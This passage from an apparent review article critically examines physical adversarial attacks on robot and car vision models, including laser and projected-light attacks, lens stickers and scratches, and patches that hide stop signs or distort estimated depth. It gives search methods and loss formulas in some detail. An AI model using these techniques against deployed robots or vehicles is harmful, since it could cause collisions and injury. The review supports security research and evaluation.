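A photograph isn't always enough to score a candidate attack on a robot, because the attacker wants the task to fail, and a photograph may not show whether it would. Watanabe and colleagues' arm failed about one trial in three without any attack, so one failure is weak evidence about a lamp setting. Testing 200 settings five times each, at a minute per trial, would take almost 17 hours. It is more practical to search in simulation and then run a few real trials, which is roughly what Watanabe and colleagues did.

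### Why a moving robot is a different target

A secure network and encrypted camera data don't stop a robot's camera from recording a printed square or a patch of coloured light. The attacker also doesn't have to compute a new attack for each image. At 30 images a second, a patch that stays in view for a one-minute task appears in 1,800 images.

The model's error then becomes a movement. Liu and colleagues point out that the consequences, such as a collision or a dropped object, can be irreversible. *Vision-Language-Action Safety* adds that a defence has little time to act, since a correct decision may be useless if it arrives too late. Each movement also changes the next image. According to *AD²* (2026), few researchers have tested attacks in this closed loop on systems that turn camera images directly into driving decisions. *Experimental Evaluation of Security Attacks on Self-Driving Car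 Platforms* (2026) cites a case in which patterns on the road surface made an automated steering system take the car out of its lane in less time than a driver needs to react.

Closed-loop control can also help a robot recover from an attack, because the robot gets a better view as it approaches an object. In *Does Physical Adversarial Example Really Matter to Autonomous Driving?*, Wang, Luo and colleagues (2023) tested this with printed stop signs designed to escape detection. They filmed the signs from distances of 4 to 45 metres and measured how often four detectors missed them. They then used these miss rates in a driving simulator with a full system for tracking, planning and control.

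The most successful attack had a 71.2% success rate against its detector, but the simulated car never ran a stop sign under any of the five attacks, in ten runs at each of three speeds. With one of the detectors, the car needed about 15 metres to brake from 30 miles per hour. When the attacked sign was 15 to 20 metres away, that detector still found it in 90.4% of frames, often enough for the tracker to register it in time.

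The 71.2% figure is misleading in another way. It is the share of frames in which the detector missed the attacked sign, averaged over nine distance ranges. The same calculation for an ordinary sign gives 66.4%, because this old detector could not detect any stop sign beyond 20 metres. The attack therefore added only about 5 percentage points.

The simulation may overstate how well the car copes with missed detections, because it dropped them at random. On a real road, misses probably come in runs, because one frame looks much like the next, and a run of misses is more likely to defeat a tracker. Although these attacks failed, others like them may succeed. When Wang, Luo and colleagues redesigned them around braking distance and the sizes at which a car sees the sign, violations rose by around 70 percentage points.

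In *Revisiting Physical-World Adversarial Attack on Traffic Sign Recognition*, members of the same group (Wang, Xie and colleagues, 2024) later applied published attacks to the sign recognition systems of four production car models. They tried 30 combinations of car, sign, attack and the vision model used to design the attack, and in 28 of them the attack had no effect. The overall success rate was 6.67%, compared with an average of 51.6% in the original papers. Some attacks, though, worked every time against a specific function of a particular car.

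One likely reason for the low rate is that these cars keep a detected sign in memory until they have passed it. Hiding a sign therefore requires the attack to succeed every time the car could detect it, while creating a false sign requires only one success. Suppose the car has ten independent chances to detect a sign. An attack that hides a real sign 90% of the time at each chance succeeds overall with probability 0.9¹⁰, or about 35%. An attack that creates a false sign only 10% of the time at each chance succeeds overall with probability 1 − 0.9¹⁰, or about 65%.

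A visuomotor policy that acts only on its latest images has no such memory. Results from cars may therefore understate the risk to a robot arm, especially one whose camera sees the patch throughout the task. An arm can still recover if it gets a clear view before it does something irreversible.

### What limits the attacker

An attack on the scene works only while the camera can see it. A passing person can block a lamp's beam, and the robot's own arm can cover a patch. The attacker also has to predict where the robot will look, which is easier at a fixed workbench than on a street.

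Attackers are also limited by what they know about the model. Makers of commercial sign recognition systems keep their models secret, so an attacker has to design the pattern on a different model and hope that it transfers. *Safety of Embodied Navigation* (Wang, Hu and Mu, 2025) surveys attacks relevant to robots that navigate buildings and streets. In its table of representative examples, four of the seven patch attacks assume white-box access. Two of the three light attacks are black-box, which is consistent with a lamp or laser having fewer settings to adjust than a patch. Secrecy protects a robot less if it runs one of the several VLA models with public weights, because an attacker can study those weights even if the robot's version has had further training.

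People may also notice the attack. Drenkow and colleagues include detection in their measure of risk:

risk = average over distance of w × (1 − P_D) × A.

Here A is the success rate at a given distance, P_D is the chance that the defender detects the attack there, and w gives more weight to success far away, where there is still time to brake. Ignoring w, a bold patch that succeeds 80% of the time but is detected half the time scores 0.40, while a subtler one that succeeds 50% of the time and is detected 10% of the time scores 0.45. The pattern with the highest success rate is therefore not always the most dangerous, and a lamp that looks like ordinary lighting could be a good choice for an attacker even if it misleads the model less often.

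### Glare, fog and traffic cones

Low sun can saturate a camera much as a laser can, and dirt on the lens hides part of every image as a sticker does. Fog and dust reduce contrast across the whole scene. Nobody optimises these conditions against a model, so they show how a system performs on poor images without an attacker.

The US road safety regulator, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), has been investigating such failures in Tesla's Full Self-Driving (FSD) since October 2024. This driver assistance system uses only cameras to monitor the road and relies on the driver to intervene. NHTSA's *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2026) lists nine crashes, one of them fatal, in conditions such as glare and airborne dust. In the crashes it reviewed, FSD did not detect the poor visibility, or did not warn the driver until immediately before impact.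 Tesla estimated that an update to its warning system might have affected three of the nine. NHTSA also suspects that limits in Tesla's data led to under-reporting.

In March 2026 NHTSA upgraded the case to an engineering analysis, which covers about 3.2 million vehicles according to Jalopnik's *NHTSA Steps Up Investigation Into Tesla FSD In Low Visibility Conditions*. In July NHTSA sent Tesla a further letter, *Information Request ID EA26002-01* (2026), asking how long the system takes to detect that its camera view is degraded and how long it then takes to alert the driver. The alleged defect is the failure to detect the problem and warn the driver, since any camera can be blinded. A system that did detect it might also respond safely to an attacker's dazzling lamp, but would help less against a printed patch, which can leave the image clear.

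Protesters have also stopped robots deliberately without any optimisation. In San Francisco in 2023, activists immobilised driverless taxis by placing traffic cones on their bonnets. They needed only physical access and an everyday object, because the cars were cautious about obstructions. This was a real attack on availability, but it provides little evidence about whether a trained pattern or a chosen colour of light would work.

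None of the research or official records discussed here documents malicious use of an optimised patch or light against a robot in service. The closest cases are researchers' own tests on production cars. The number of papers does not show how often such attacks happen, and Liu and colleagues stress the same about their own collection of 58 attack records. The lack of known attacks is also weak evidence that they are rare. An attacker can switch off a lamp or remove a sticker afterwards, and an investigator who finds a robot's mistake may have no reason to suspect the lighting.

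## How can light or a mark on the lens mislead object recognition?

The light and lens attacks that researchers now try on robots grew out of experiments on object recognition between 2019 and 2022. Most of those experiments targeted ResNet-50, a mid-2010s classifier that sorts photographs into the 1,000 categories of ImageNet, so their success rates are weak evidence about current robots. Researchers still use the same method, in which they describe a light with a few numbers, search for the most harmful values, and reproduce the result with a real lamp.

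### Drawing a beam or a shadow

Duan and colleagues' 2021 laser-beam attack treats the beam as a coloured stripe laid over the photograph. The stripe is defined by its wavelength, which sets the colour, its width, its intensity, and the angle r and intercept b that place it along the line y = tan(r)·x + b. The attacker draws the stripe on a stored image, reads the classifier's confidence in the correct label, and keeps any change to the stripe that lowers it. Hu, Shi and Tian report in *Adversarial Color Projection* (2022) that the attack caused an error on 95.1% of 1,000 digital images, after an average of 834 queries to the classifier.

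Zhong and colleagues' 2022 shadow attack darkens the target instead of adding light. It multiplies the brightness inside a polygon by a factor below 1, so the attacker mainly chooses where to put the polygon's corners. Shadows are strongest in direct sun, where a lamp has the least effect. However, something has to block the sun, and Hu and colleagues object that cardboard close enough to shade a sign may make people suspicious.

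The shadow attack and Hu and colleagues' own projector attack both search with particle swarm optimisation. Each particle is one candidate setting θ, a list of numbers for position, colour and so on, which moves with a velocity v. After every round,

v ← ωv + c₁r₁(p − θ) + c₂r₂(g − θ), and then θ ← θ + v.

Here p is the best setting this particle has found, g is the best that any particle has found, r₁ and r₂ are random numbers between 0 and 1, and ω, c₁ and c₂ are fixed weights. The particles move towards settings that have already worked, with enough randomness to keep exploring. The best setting is the one that gives the lowest model confidence in the correct label, so a black-box attacker who can see the model's scores can run the search.

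An attack can have a high success rate after hundreds of queries even if few light settings fool the classifier. If a random setting fools it 1% of the time, 200 independent tries succeed at least once with probability 1 − 0.99²⁰⁰, or about 87%. Real tries are less independent, because some images are much easier to disturb than others.

The digital overlay also gives the attacker more freedom than a lamp would. These studies blend the chosen colour into the image. Blending green at half strength into a white pixel changes it from (1, 1, 1) to (0.5, 1, 0.5), lowering the red and blue values. A real green lamp could not lower them, and with fixed camera settings the pixel would stay white.

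Light attacks are also hard to make work from different viewpoints. Sun, Huang and Wei (2024), in *Embodied Laser Attack*, argue that EOT helps lasers less than it helps printed patches, because a plain beam has too few adjustable properties for one setting to work from everywhere. Their attack uses a separate sensor to track the approaching car, estimates how the sign looks from the car, and adjusts the beam as the car moves. This is harder than leaving a lamp switched on, because the attacker has to keep tracking the car and aiming the beam.

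### The trials behind the success rates

In 2022, Hu and co-authors tested three attacks similar to the laser beam. Colour projection lights an object with a single colour from a projector. *Adversarial Neon Beam* (Hu, Shi and Li, 2022) used round patches of coloured light, and *Adversarial Laser Spot* (Hu, Wang and colleagues, 2022) used clusters of small laser spots. The table gives the share of images or photographs that ResNet-50 labelled wrongly. The success counts were calculated from the published percentages and totals.

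| Attack | 1,000 digital images | Indoor photographs | Outdoor photographs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Laser beam | 95.1% | 100% | 77.4% |
| Colour projection | 97.6% | 74 of 74 (100%) | 92 of 112 (82.14%) |
| Neon beam | 84.4% | 36 of 36 (100%) | 108 of 132 (81.82%) |
| Laser spots | 75.8% to 87.7%, by colour | 25 of 25 (100%) | 72 of 108 (66.7%) |

Even if every photograph were an independent trial, 92 successes out of 112 would be compatible with a true rate from about 74% to 88%. The range for the neon beam is almost the same, and both include the laser beam's 77.4%, so the evidence that the newer attacks beat the older one is weak.

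All 112 outdoor trials of colour projection used street signs, so they are more like repeated measurements of one situation than 112 independent tests. Street signs are also easy to misclassify. In the lens sticker experiments of Li and colleagues, ResNet-50 recognised only 64% of ImageNet's street signs with nothing on the lens. Hu and colleagues chose the objects for the indoor trials, including a broom and a jersey, so the 100% rate applies to favourable cases.

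The viewing angle strongly affects the results. Laser spots fooled the classifier in 29 of 36 photographs taken head-on and 28 of 36 at 30 degrees, but only 15 of 36 at 45 degrees. When Hu and colleagues compare laser spots with the laser beam, they use only the head-on rate, 80.56%. For the neon beam, they report success rates of 100% at 0 and 30 degrees and 33.3% at 45 degrees, so the overall rate depends on how many photographs they took at each angle.

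Digital and physical rates in the same row also come from somewhat different attacks, so a lower physical rate does not measure how much the camera and surroundings weaken an attack. The digital colour projections were four-sided shapes that could cover part of the object, while the physical ones covered all of it. The digital neon attack used 20 beams, and the physical one used at most four.

A light attack that works outdoors does not necessarily work in sunlight. Hu and colleagues describe colour projection as a danger in low light. In their laser spot paper, they write that earlier light attacks stop working in well-lit daytime scenes, and they present laser spots as the first light attack to work by day. This is probably possible because a laser concentrates its light on a small area.

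The biggest gap is that the physical trials had no random control. In digital tests, a plain grey projection caused errors 77.8% of the time, compared with 98.1% for the most effective colour. This suggests that much of the harm comes from covering part of the picture with almost anything. The attack's success rate also rose with intensity, from 24.6% at the weakest level tested to 97.5% at the strongest.

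After examining the wrong labels, Hu and colleagues suggest that the light adds features of another object without hiding the real one. ResNet-50 often labelled images with neon beams as "shower curtain" or "mosquito net", and the coloured haze looks a little like translucent fabric. Images with laser spots were often labelled "hair slide", a category whose training photographs contain many shiny plastic crystals.

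Tests on other models partly support the earlier guess that light attacks transfer well. In digital tests, colour projections that had fooled ResNet-50 also fooled seven other classifiers between 53% and 82% of the time. The physical results vary much more. All 29 head-on laser spot photographs that had fooled ResNet-50 also fooled DenseNet, but only three fooled Inception v3. At 45 degrees, neon beams fooled nine of ten other models in fewer than a quarter of the photographs. No one tested whether a random light might also fool several models at once.

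Together, the trials are good evidence that coloured light can make ResNet-50 mislabel a street sign seen from near the front. They are not enough to establish a precise success rate or rank the attacks. Chengyin Hu is the first author of all three papers, so they are not independent replications.

### Why a dot on the lens becomes a blur

A camera lens collects light from each point in the scene across its whole opening and focuses it to one point on the sensor. A small dot on the lens blocks only some of that light, so the point behind it looks dimmer or tinted but does not disappear. If the opening is 2 mm across and the dot is 1 mm across, the dot covers a quarter of the opening's area and blocks at most a quarter of the light from any point. A dot half as wide blocks at most a sixteenth, but its smudge in the image is nearly as large, because the smudge's size depends mainly on the width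 of the opening.

Li and colleagues printed dots of different sizes and found that, below a certain size, a smaller dot produced a fainter smudge rather than a smaller one. A lens sticker therefore cannot reproduce the fine patterns of additive noise. Scratches on the lens, which researchers have also used to alter estimated depth, are likewise out of focus.

To stay within this limit, the sticker's designers made real dots before designing the attack. They photographed the same scene with and without a printed dot, then adjusted the size, opacity and softness in the blending formula until the simulated dot matched the real one. After repeating this for 50 dots, they fixed those values and searched only over positions and printable colours.

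Restricting the attack to printable dots made it much weaker. A digital version with no limits on the dots' size, opacity or colour made the classifier label 83% of street signs as a projector, but it used dots too opaque to escape notice and colours that a transparent sticker could not reproduce. Six printable dots designed to produce the label "guitar pick" succeeded on 34% of street signs.

For the physical test, Li and colleagues filmed objects through stickers for five combinations of object and target label, with 1,000 frames for each.

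| Object and target label | Correct label | Target label | Another wrong label |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keyboard as mouse | 27.1% | 54.8% | 18.1% |
| Keyboard as space bar | 32.0% | 52.2% | 15.8% |
| Street sign as guitar pick | 19.4% | 60.5% | 20.1% |
| Street sign as envelope | 22.2% | 52.5% | 25.3% |
| Coffee mug as candle | 33.0% | 42.7% | 24.3% |

Neighbouring frames of a video look alike, so the results are closer to five trials than to 5,000. They also include no video shot through a clean lens, though the choice of label partly makes up for the missing comparison. An ordinary smudge might stop a classifier from recognising a street sign, but it would be unlikely to produce "guitar pick" in 605 frames out of 1,000. The "space bar" result is less convincing because every keyboard has one, so the classifier might give that label even through a clean lens.

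Hu and colleagues compare their 97.6% success rate for colour projection with 49.6% for the lens sticker, but the comparison is misleading because only the sticker attack was targeted.

### Hiding stop signs from a detector

A classifier gives one label for the whole picture, so a lens sticker has to change only that label. But a detector scores thousands of candidate boxes in each image, and a stop sign can appear in any of them. In *The Translucent Patch*, Zolfi, Kravchik and colleagues (2020) aimed to make a sticker that hides every stop sign from a detector while still letting it detect cars, pedestrians and other objects, a harder goal than Li and colleagues had.

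Their patch consists of soft, coloured ovals. With white-box access to the detector, a gradient search adjusts the ovals to minimise

L = w₁C + w₂O + w₃D + w₄N.

C is the detector's confidence that a box contains an object, multiplied by its confidence that the object is a stop sign. O measures how well the predicted box overlaps the real sign. D is the average change in confidence for the other classes, and including it distinguishes this attack from simply blinding the camera. N measures how far the colours are from ones a printer can produce. The weights w balance the four aims.

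Zolfi and colleagues tested the printed patch by putting it on a camera that filmed driving videos on a computer screen. They counted how many objects the detector found through a clean lens but missed through each of four coverings.

| Covering on the lens | Stop signs missed | Other objects missed |
|---|---|---|
| Optimised patch | 42.27% | 21.54% |
| Random patch with the same number of shapes | 20.57% | 19.27% |
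| Plain film, first colour | 93.3% | 82.7% |
| Plain film, second colour | 98.9% | 81.6% |

Judging by the random patch, about half of the misses would have happened without optimisation. Optimising the design raised the miss rate by about 22 percentage points for stop signs and only 2 for other objects. Plain film hid far more signs than the optimised patch, but it hid most other things too. Optimisation therefore made the attack more selective, not stronger. Selectivity helps an attacker because a camera that suddenly misses four objects in five looks broken, while one that still finds most cars and pedestrians may pass a simple check.

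A screen has a much smaller range of brightness than a street, and sunlight on a real sticker could add glare. The miss rate also does not measure whether a car would stop. Zolfi and colleagues noticed that the detector often found the sign late, leaving little time to respond, but a late detection may still come soon enough, as in the earlier stop sign simulations.

In digital tests, the patch also worked on detectors it had not been designed for. Average precision for stop signs, which reflects both missed signs and false alarms, fell from 95.2% to 52.7% on the detector used to design the patch and from 94.3% to 54.5% on a different detector, Faster R-CNN.

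The same paper describes a demonstration on a Tesla Model X. Film over the front camera made the car display a red traffic light as green, and film of another colour hid a stop sign. Both films were plain sheets of colour, so the demonstration shows that tinting a production car's camera can change what the car displays, but not that the optimised patch works on that car.

### Localised light against vision-language models

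Research has since moved from classifiers with a fixed list of labels to vision-language models. CLIP, a common type, uses one network to turn an image into a list of numbers and another to do the same for text. It classifies an image by finding the label whose numbers most closely match the image's. Many larger models use a CLIP network as their image encoder, so light that misleads the encoder may affect every model that uses it.

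*Challenging Vision-Language Models with Physically Deployable Multimodal Semantic Lighting Attacks*, from April 2026, tests a small triangle of coloured light. Chengyin Hu is one of its authors, and the design closely follows the earlier work. Nine numbers describe the triangle: two for its position, one for its size, three for its colour and three for its corners. A genetic algorithm searches for good values. It scores a group of triangles, keeps the best, mixes their settings and makes random changes before scoring the next group. The score to minimise is

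log p(correct label) − H,

where p is the model's probability and H is the entropy of its predictions, which is high when the probability is spread over many labels. The attack thus pushes down the correct answer and rewards general confusion. For each image, the search could test up to about 10,000 triangles.

The digital test used 300 photographs from COCO, a standard collection of everyday scenes, with 80 possible labels. The table shows how many photographs each of four CLIP models classified correctly, and includes results for three earlier lighting attacks on the same images.

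| Lighting | OpenCLIP | Meta-CLIP | EVA-CLIP | OpenAI CLIP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unaltered | 97% | 98% | 98% | 93% |
| Natural light attack | 94% | 97% | 97% | 93% |
| Shadow attack | 84% | 82% | 95% | 79% |
| Illumination transformation attack | 46% | 64% | 84% | 51% |
| Coloured triangle | 29% | 23% | 36% | 11% |

Shadows designed to fool traffic sign classifiers had fairly little effect here, while the triangle caused large losses on every model. The test did not include triangles with random settings, so it cannot show how much of the loss came from the search.

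The triangles also disrupted models that describe pictures or answer questions about them. LLaVA-1.5 answered 68% of questions correctly on the unaltered images and 24% with the triangle, and five other models fell by 38 to 57 percentage points. In one case a model counted about 100 bears instead of three. The researchers found these triangles by attacking CLIP image encoders of the types the larger models use, which is easier than attacking an unknown model. All the models date from 2024 or earlier, so the results do not show how newer ones would respond.

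The physical evidence is much more limited. The researchers projected triangles onto real objects and filmed them for five to seven seconds with a phone on a tripod. They had optimised each triangle on frames from a video of the same scene, so the attack did not have to work despite a change of viewpoint, as it would on a moving robot. They report success for individual videos but no overall success rate, and they did not test a random light.

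Those few videos also reversed the digital ranking. OpenAI CLIP lost the most accuracy in the digital test but was among the harder models to fool with real light. EVA-CLIP lost the least accuracy digitally, yet real light misled it in a larger share of frames. With so few examples, the reversal could be chance, but it is a reason not to use digital scores to decide which image encoder is safest for a robot.

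## How can light and patches mislead depth estimated from a single camera?

The attacks on recognition changed the label a model gave an object. A robot also needs to know how far away the object is, which some systems estimate from a single camera image (monocular depth estimation). Light or a patch can make a parked car appear several metres nearer or farther than it is, or make furniture blend into the wall behind it.

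### What one image leaves out

A camera records the direction that light comes from, but not how far it has travelled. An object of height H at distance z has a height in the image of

s = fH/z,

where f is the camera's focal length measured in pixels. If f is 1,000 pixels, a car 1.5 metres high and 20 metres away is 75 pixels tall in the image. So is a 15-centimetre toy car 2 metres away. Unless H is known, s alone cannot give z.

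Depth models fill this gap with regularities learned from training images. For example, most cars are about the same height, so a car that looks smaller is probably farther away. In *SwitchPatch*, Jiang, Wu and colleagues (2025) applied the same idea by hand, calculating the distance to a parked car from its known height.

An object's position in the frame is another cue to its depth. On flat ground, the base of an object appears fh/z pixels below the horizon, where h is the camera's height. For a camera 1.2 metres up, the base of the car is 60 pixels below the horizon at 20 metres and 46 pixels below at 26 metres. Combining the two formulas shows that this distance below the horizon equals (h/H)s, so size and position should agree. When Cheng, Liang and colleagues pasted cars into street photographs for *Physical Attack on Monocular Depth Estimation with Optimal Adversarial Patches* (2022),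 they therefore placed smaller cars higher up, so that the patch was the only misleading thing in the picture.

Texture and shading help a model estimate depth from a single image because texture looks finer with distance and shading shows how a surface curves or tilts. *Scratched Lenses, Shifted Depth* (He, Zhuang and colleagues, 2026) also lists outlines, highlights and the place where an object meets the ground. The study did not test these cues separately, so its results don't show which one an attack disturbs most. A bright line across a car's bumper can interfere with several of them at once, and a depth model receives it as ordinary pixels whether it comes from the scene or the lens.

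A patch or projected light can also alter the predicted depth well outside its borders. A depth network first shrinks the image to a coarse internal map, often a thirty-second of the original width, and then expands that map into a full-size depth map. Each coarse cell is computed from a wide area of the image and influences a block of at least 32 × 32 output pixels. The network has also learned that neighbouring parts of a car are usually at similar distances, so false evidence about the boot can change the predicted distance of the whole car.

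### Printed patches

Cheng and colleagues made use of this spread. Their patch, disguised as rust or dirt, covered a ninth of a car's rear. To design it, they minimised the average of

(1/D)²

over every pixel of the car, where D is the predicted depth. As D grows, 1/D approaches zero, so lowering this loss pushes the car towards the far background. The average also ran over many scenes, sizes and lighting conditions, as in EOT.

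When the loss covered only the pixels under the patch, the estimated depth was wrong by at least 10 metres for 23% of the car's pixels. This rose to 52% when the loss covered the whole car, and to 65% when the method also searched for the best patch position. In 100 digital scenes with the car 7 metres away, the mean depth error was 16.8 metres for the depth model Monodepth2, 15.2 for DepthHints and 6.3 for ManyDepth.

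Cheng and colleagues filmed a car on three real-world road routes, with and without the printed patch. The mean depth error was 7.77 metres over 1,278 frames with the patch and 0.64 metres over 1,291 frames without it. They also converted each depth map into a cloud of 3D points and ran an object detector on it. The detector found the car in 90.7% of frames without the patch and 5.2% with it. The result held on all three routes, which is stronger evidence than the number of frames because neighbouring frames are so similar. However, the car had no sticker of any kind in the comparison drives, so they do not show how much an ordinary dirty sticker would have affected the results.

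Guesmi, Hanif and colleagues (2023), in *APARATE*, let the attacker choose a target depth, such as that of the background. Their loss is

L = (error under the patch)² + error on the rest of the object,

where the error is the gap between the predicted and target depths. They square the first term so that the optimisation concentrates on the rest of the object. For a single pixel, this works only while the gap is below half a unit, because above that the squared term has the steeper slope. They report a mean depth error of more than 14 metres, with the patch affecting up to 99% of the target region.

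Guesmi and colleagues also claim that earlier patches, including Cheng's, changed depth only where the patch lay. This conflicts with the 65% that Cheng and colleagues measured. Guesmi and colleagues based their claim on their own reproduction of the earlier method, so the difference may come from how they rebuilt it.

### Projected light in a miniature room

Kusakabe and colleagues used a projector to try to make furniture disappear from a model's depth map. They searched for patterns in the real scene, using the method described earlier. A pattern scored well if it brought the furniture's predicted depth close to what the model predicted for the same area with the furniture removed.

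The room was a one-twelfth scale model. A single image does not reveal scale, so a miniature photographed from close up can look much like a full-sized room. But a full-sized cupboard has 144 times the surface area, so lighting it to the same brightness would take 144 times as much light.

Most of the tests used a 2016 indoor depth model by Laina and colleagues. Under the projected light, the left half of a gas stove vanished from the depth map, as did all of a sofa except an armrest that the projector did not light. The final test used the small version of Depth Anything v2, a much newer model. It placed most of a locker at the depth of the wall, although the locker's edges remained.

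Kusakabe and colleagues measure the effect with a "presence rate" instead of an error in metres. For each pixel of the object, they calculate

|predicted depth − background depth| / |original depth − background depth|,

and then take the average. A value of 1 means that the object is fully present, and 0 means that it has merged with the background. The locker scored 0.312. If it stood 2 metres away and the wall 3 metres away, an even shift of that size would put it at about 2.7 metres.

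Each search was long. The one against Depth Anything v2 evaluated about 54,000 patterns, which would take 15 hours at one pattern per second. Kusakabe and colleagues report one result for each combination of object, model and search method, with no repeats. They also report no test with plain white or random light, so some of the loss may come from strong light washing out the furniture's surface.

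The attack's patterns were strong enough for people to notice. A pattern designed in simulation removed half of the simulated locker but had much less effect when projected onto the real one. The camera stayed still during the tests, so they do not show whether a pattern would keep working as a robot moved.

### A scratch that headlights turn into a streak

The lens stickers in the previous section affected every image. SLASH, an attack by He and colleagues, uses a small scratch on the lens or on a clear cover in front of it. The scratch has almost no effect in ordinary light, but it scatters some of the light from a headlight or bright reflection into a long streak across the image. The attacker needs access to the camera only once.

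The streak depends on both the scratch and the light. He and colleagues treat the scratch as a straight line and project it onto the image. The streak is centred on the point of that line nearest to the light, and its strength falls with the distance d between them as

exp(−d²/2σ²),

where σ sets how quickly it fades. If the light is on the target car, the streak moves with the car from frame to frame. The attacker can choose where to put the scratch but cannot adjust it for each image, so the search looks for one pair of scratches that shifts the car's average predicted distance over a whole sequence.

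The digital tests used 892 frames from 33 scenes in nuScenes, a public collection of driving recordings, and targeted three depth models. The table gives the change in predicted distance as a percentage of the true distance. A negative number means the car appears nearer.

| Model and time of day | Random scratches | Optimised to look nearer | Optimised to look farther |
|---|---|---|---|
| Monodepth2, day | −3.0 | −20.3 | +14.3 |
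| Monodepth2, night | −7.8 | −29.1 | +8.5 |
| md4all, day | −1.1 | −15.7 | +11.5 |
| md4all, night | −3.3 | −32.4 | +23.0 |
| DCPI-Depth, day | −0.6 | −9.3 | +5.0 |
| DCPI-Depth, night | +6.2 | −8.8 | +35.9 |

The random control shows that optimisation matters, but it may understate the harm from an ordinary scratch because it averages positive and negative shifts, which can cancel out.

These numbers are the changes caused by the scratch, not the final errors. At night, md4all already overestimated distances by 13.9% on clean images. For a car 20 metres away, the attack that makes it look nearer would move the average prediction from 22.8 metres to 16.3. Monodepth2 underestimated distances at night by 11.2%, so the attack that makes a car look farther away reduced its average error to 2.7%. That attack counts as successful because it moved the prediction in the intended direction, even though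 it made the prediction more accurate.

An attacker has to make the scratch before knowing which cars the camera will film. On new scenes and vehicles seen from similar positions, the scratches kept between 24% and 92% of their effect, depending on the model, time of day and direction. The largest placement error tested reduced one daytime shift from 14.3% to 1.2%.

For the physical tests, He and colleagues filmed the same car with two cameras mounted together, one behind a scratched cover and one behind a clean cover. They had optimised the scratches on nuScenes and did not adjust them for the new site. The effect was strongest when the approaching car was about 15 to 30 metres away. In the strongest daytime case, md4all estimated the car's distance as about 26 metres with the scratched cover and 20 metres with the clean one. When comparing SLASH with earlier attacks, He and colleagues report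 shifts of about 4.7 metres by day and 7.0 metres at night.

Two controls support the explanation. With the car's lights off, the scratched cover changed md4all's average prediction by only 0.1%. With clean covers on both cameras, the predictions differed by up to about 1.5% in daylight and by 3.3% at night for md4all, less than the main effects. The researchers had no independent measurement of distance outdoors, so they used the clean camera's prediction as the reference. They ran all the tests at one site with one target vehicle and do not report how many recordings they made.

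SLASH fails when there is no small, bright light source, when the streak misses the car, or when streaks from many other lights cover the car and mask the intended one. Some apparent successes are caused by glare rather than the scratch. With the headlights pointing straight at the cameras, a detector lost the car in every frame from the scratched camera and in 6.1% of frames from the clean one, but with high beams it lost the car in every frame from both. He and colleagues did not test cameras behind a windscreen, where curved, coated glass might change the streak.

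### A patch that changes with the light

An ordinary patch affects every vehicle whose camera picks it up, so people have more chances to notice that something is wrong. Jiang and colleagues designed a patch to have no effect in normal light, but to make a car look nearer under one colour of light and farther away under another. Coloured light changes the pattern that reaches the camera, so the model can receive several different images from one printed patch.

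To find such a patch, they add up one loss for each condition:

L = L(normal light) + w₁L(first colour) + w₂L(second colour) + L(appearance).

The first term keeps the predicted depth correct without coloured light, and the last keeps the patch smooth and natural-looking. The weights w₁ and w₂ balance the two attacks. The patch has to satisfy every condition at once, so each added condition leaves fewer patches that work.

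In digital tests, Jiang and colleagues counted a shift of at least 14% as a success, which is 1.4 metres for a car 10 metres away. They also required the prediction to stay within 5% of the true distance in normal light. All the conditions were met in 84.8% of tests for Monodepth2, 73.2% for ManyDepth, 65.3% for Depth Anything and 56.2% for MiDaS. When they used a patch on a model it had not been designed for, the success rate never exceeded 18.5%. An attacker who does not know the model would therefore have little chance of controlling both effects.

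The physical test used a parked car with the patch on its rear. A second vehicle drove towards it four times: with no patch, with the patch alone, and with the patch under each of two colours of light. The analysis covered 200 frames and three models. Depending on the model and distance, the car appeared nearer by at least the threshold in 31% to 71% of frames under one colour, and farther away in 27% to 46% under the other. Both effects weakened with distance. For Monodepth2 at the original threshold, the highest rates were 66.7% for nearer and 45.8% for farther. Raising the threshold to a 26% shift reduced these rates to 32.4% and 28.1%.

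Each condition was tested in only one drive, so these percentages describe four recordings, not 200 independent trials. No drive tested coloured light on a car without the patch, so the results cannot separate the effect of the pattern from that of the light. The paper also gives inconsistent details of the test, including the colours and whether the approach began 10 or 15 metres away.

Bright surroundings probably defeat this attack. Jiang and colleagues tested the effect of sunlight on attacks against traffic-sign detection, not depth estimation. The attack fully succeeded in 48.7% of cases at twilight but in only 0.1% in the early afternoon, when the sun overwhelmed the coloured light. The rate at night was 3.6%, mainly because the detector could barely detect the sign even without an attack. In digital depth tests, dimming one colour to a quarter of its full strength cut the success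 rate against Monodepth2 from 80.8% to 25.8%.

### From a wrong distance to late braking

Kusakabe, Jiang and their colleagues measured effects only on the depth map. Cheng, He and their colleagues also measured effects on the output of a 3D object detector, but not on driving. The vehicles in the road tests carried cameras, but the predicted distances did not control their brakes.

A simple calculation shows how an error might matter. Suppose a car travels at 50 km/h, or 13.9 metres per second, towards a parked vehicle. Its control system takes 0.3 seconds to respond and then brakes at 6 metres per second squared. The stopping distance is

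vt + v²/(2a) = 4.2 + 16.1 = 20.2 metres, to the nearest tenth.

If the system allows a further 2 metres for safety, it should start to respond when the parked vehicle is 22.2 metres away. Suppose the depth model overestimates distances by 30%, about the strongest daytime effect in the SLASH trials. The predicted distance then reaches 22.2 metres when the true distance is 17.1 metres. The car travels 4.2 metres before the brakes act, which leaves 12.9 metres for braking, and it hits the parked vehicle at about 22 km/h.

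Cheng and colleagues used a distance of 7 metres in their digital tests because an online calculator gave that as the braking distance at 25 miles per hour. That figure assumes no delay and almost the hardest braking that tyres allow on a dry road. Under the gentler assumptions above, a car at that speed needs nearly 14 metres to stop, so an attack that works only at 7 metres would come too late to affect normal braking. Their patch also worked from farther away, with a mean error of more than 3 metres at distances up to 35 metres.

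A real car might also recover. The calculation assumes that the error stays at 30% until braking begins and that the car never brakes harder. In the SLASH trials the effect weakened below about 15 metres, so the system might detect the error during the approach. If the car then braked at 8 metres per second squared from the start of braking, it would stop about 0.9 metres short of the parked vehicle.

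## How can they mislead stereo and depth cameras, and robots that steer by depth?

A single-camera depth model relies on learned cues, such as the usual size of a car, which an attacker can falsify. Many drones and mobile robots measure distance more directly, with either a pair of cameras or a sensor that emits its own light. A pair of cameras can measure distance without assuming an object's size, but its software has to match points between the two images, and light or a printed pattern can cause false matches.

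### Distance from two images

Suppose two identical cameras point in the same direction, with the second a distance B to the right of the first. A point at distance Z ahead and X to the side of the left camera appears in the left image at the horizontal position

x_L = fX/Z,

where f is again the focal length in pixels. The same point is X − B to the side of the right camera, so it appears there at x_R = f(X − B)/Z. The difference between the two positions is the disparity,

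d = x_L − x_R = fB/Z,

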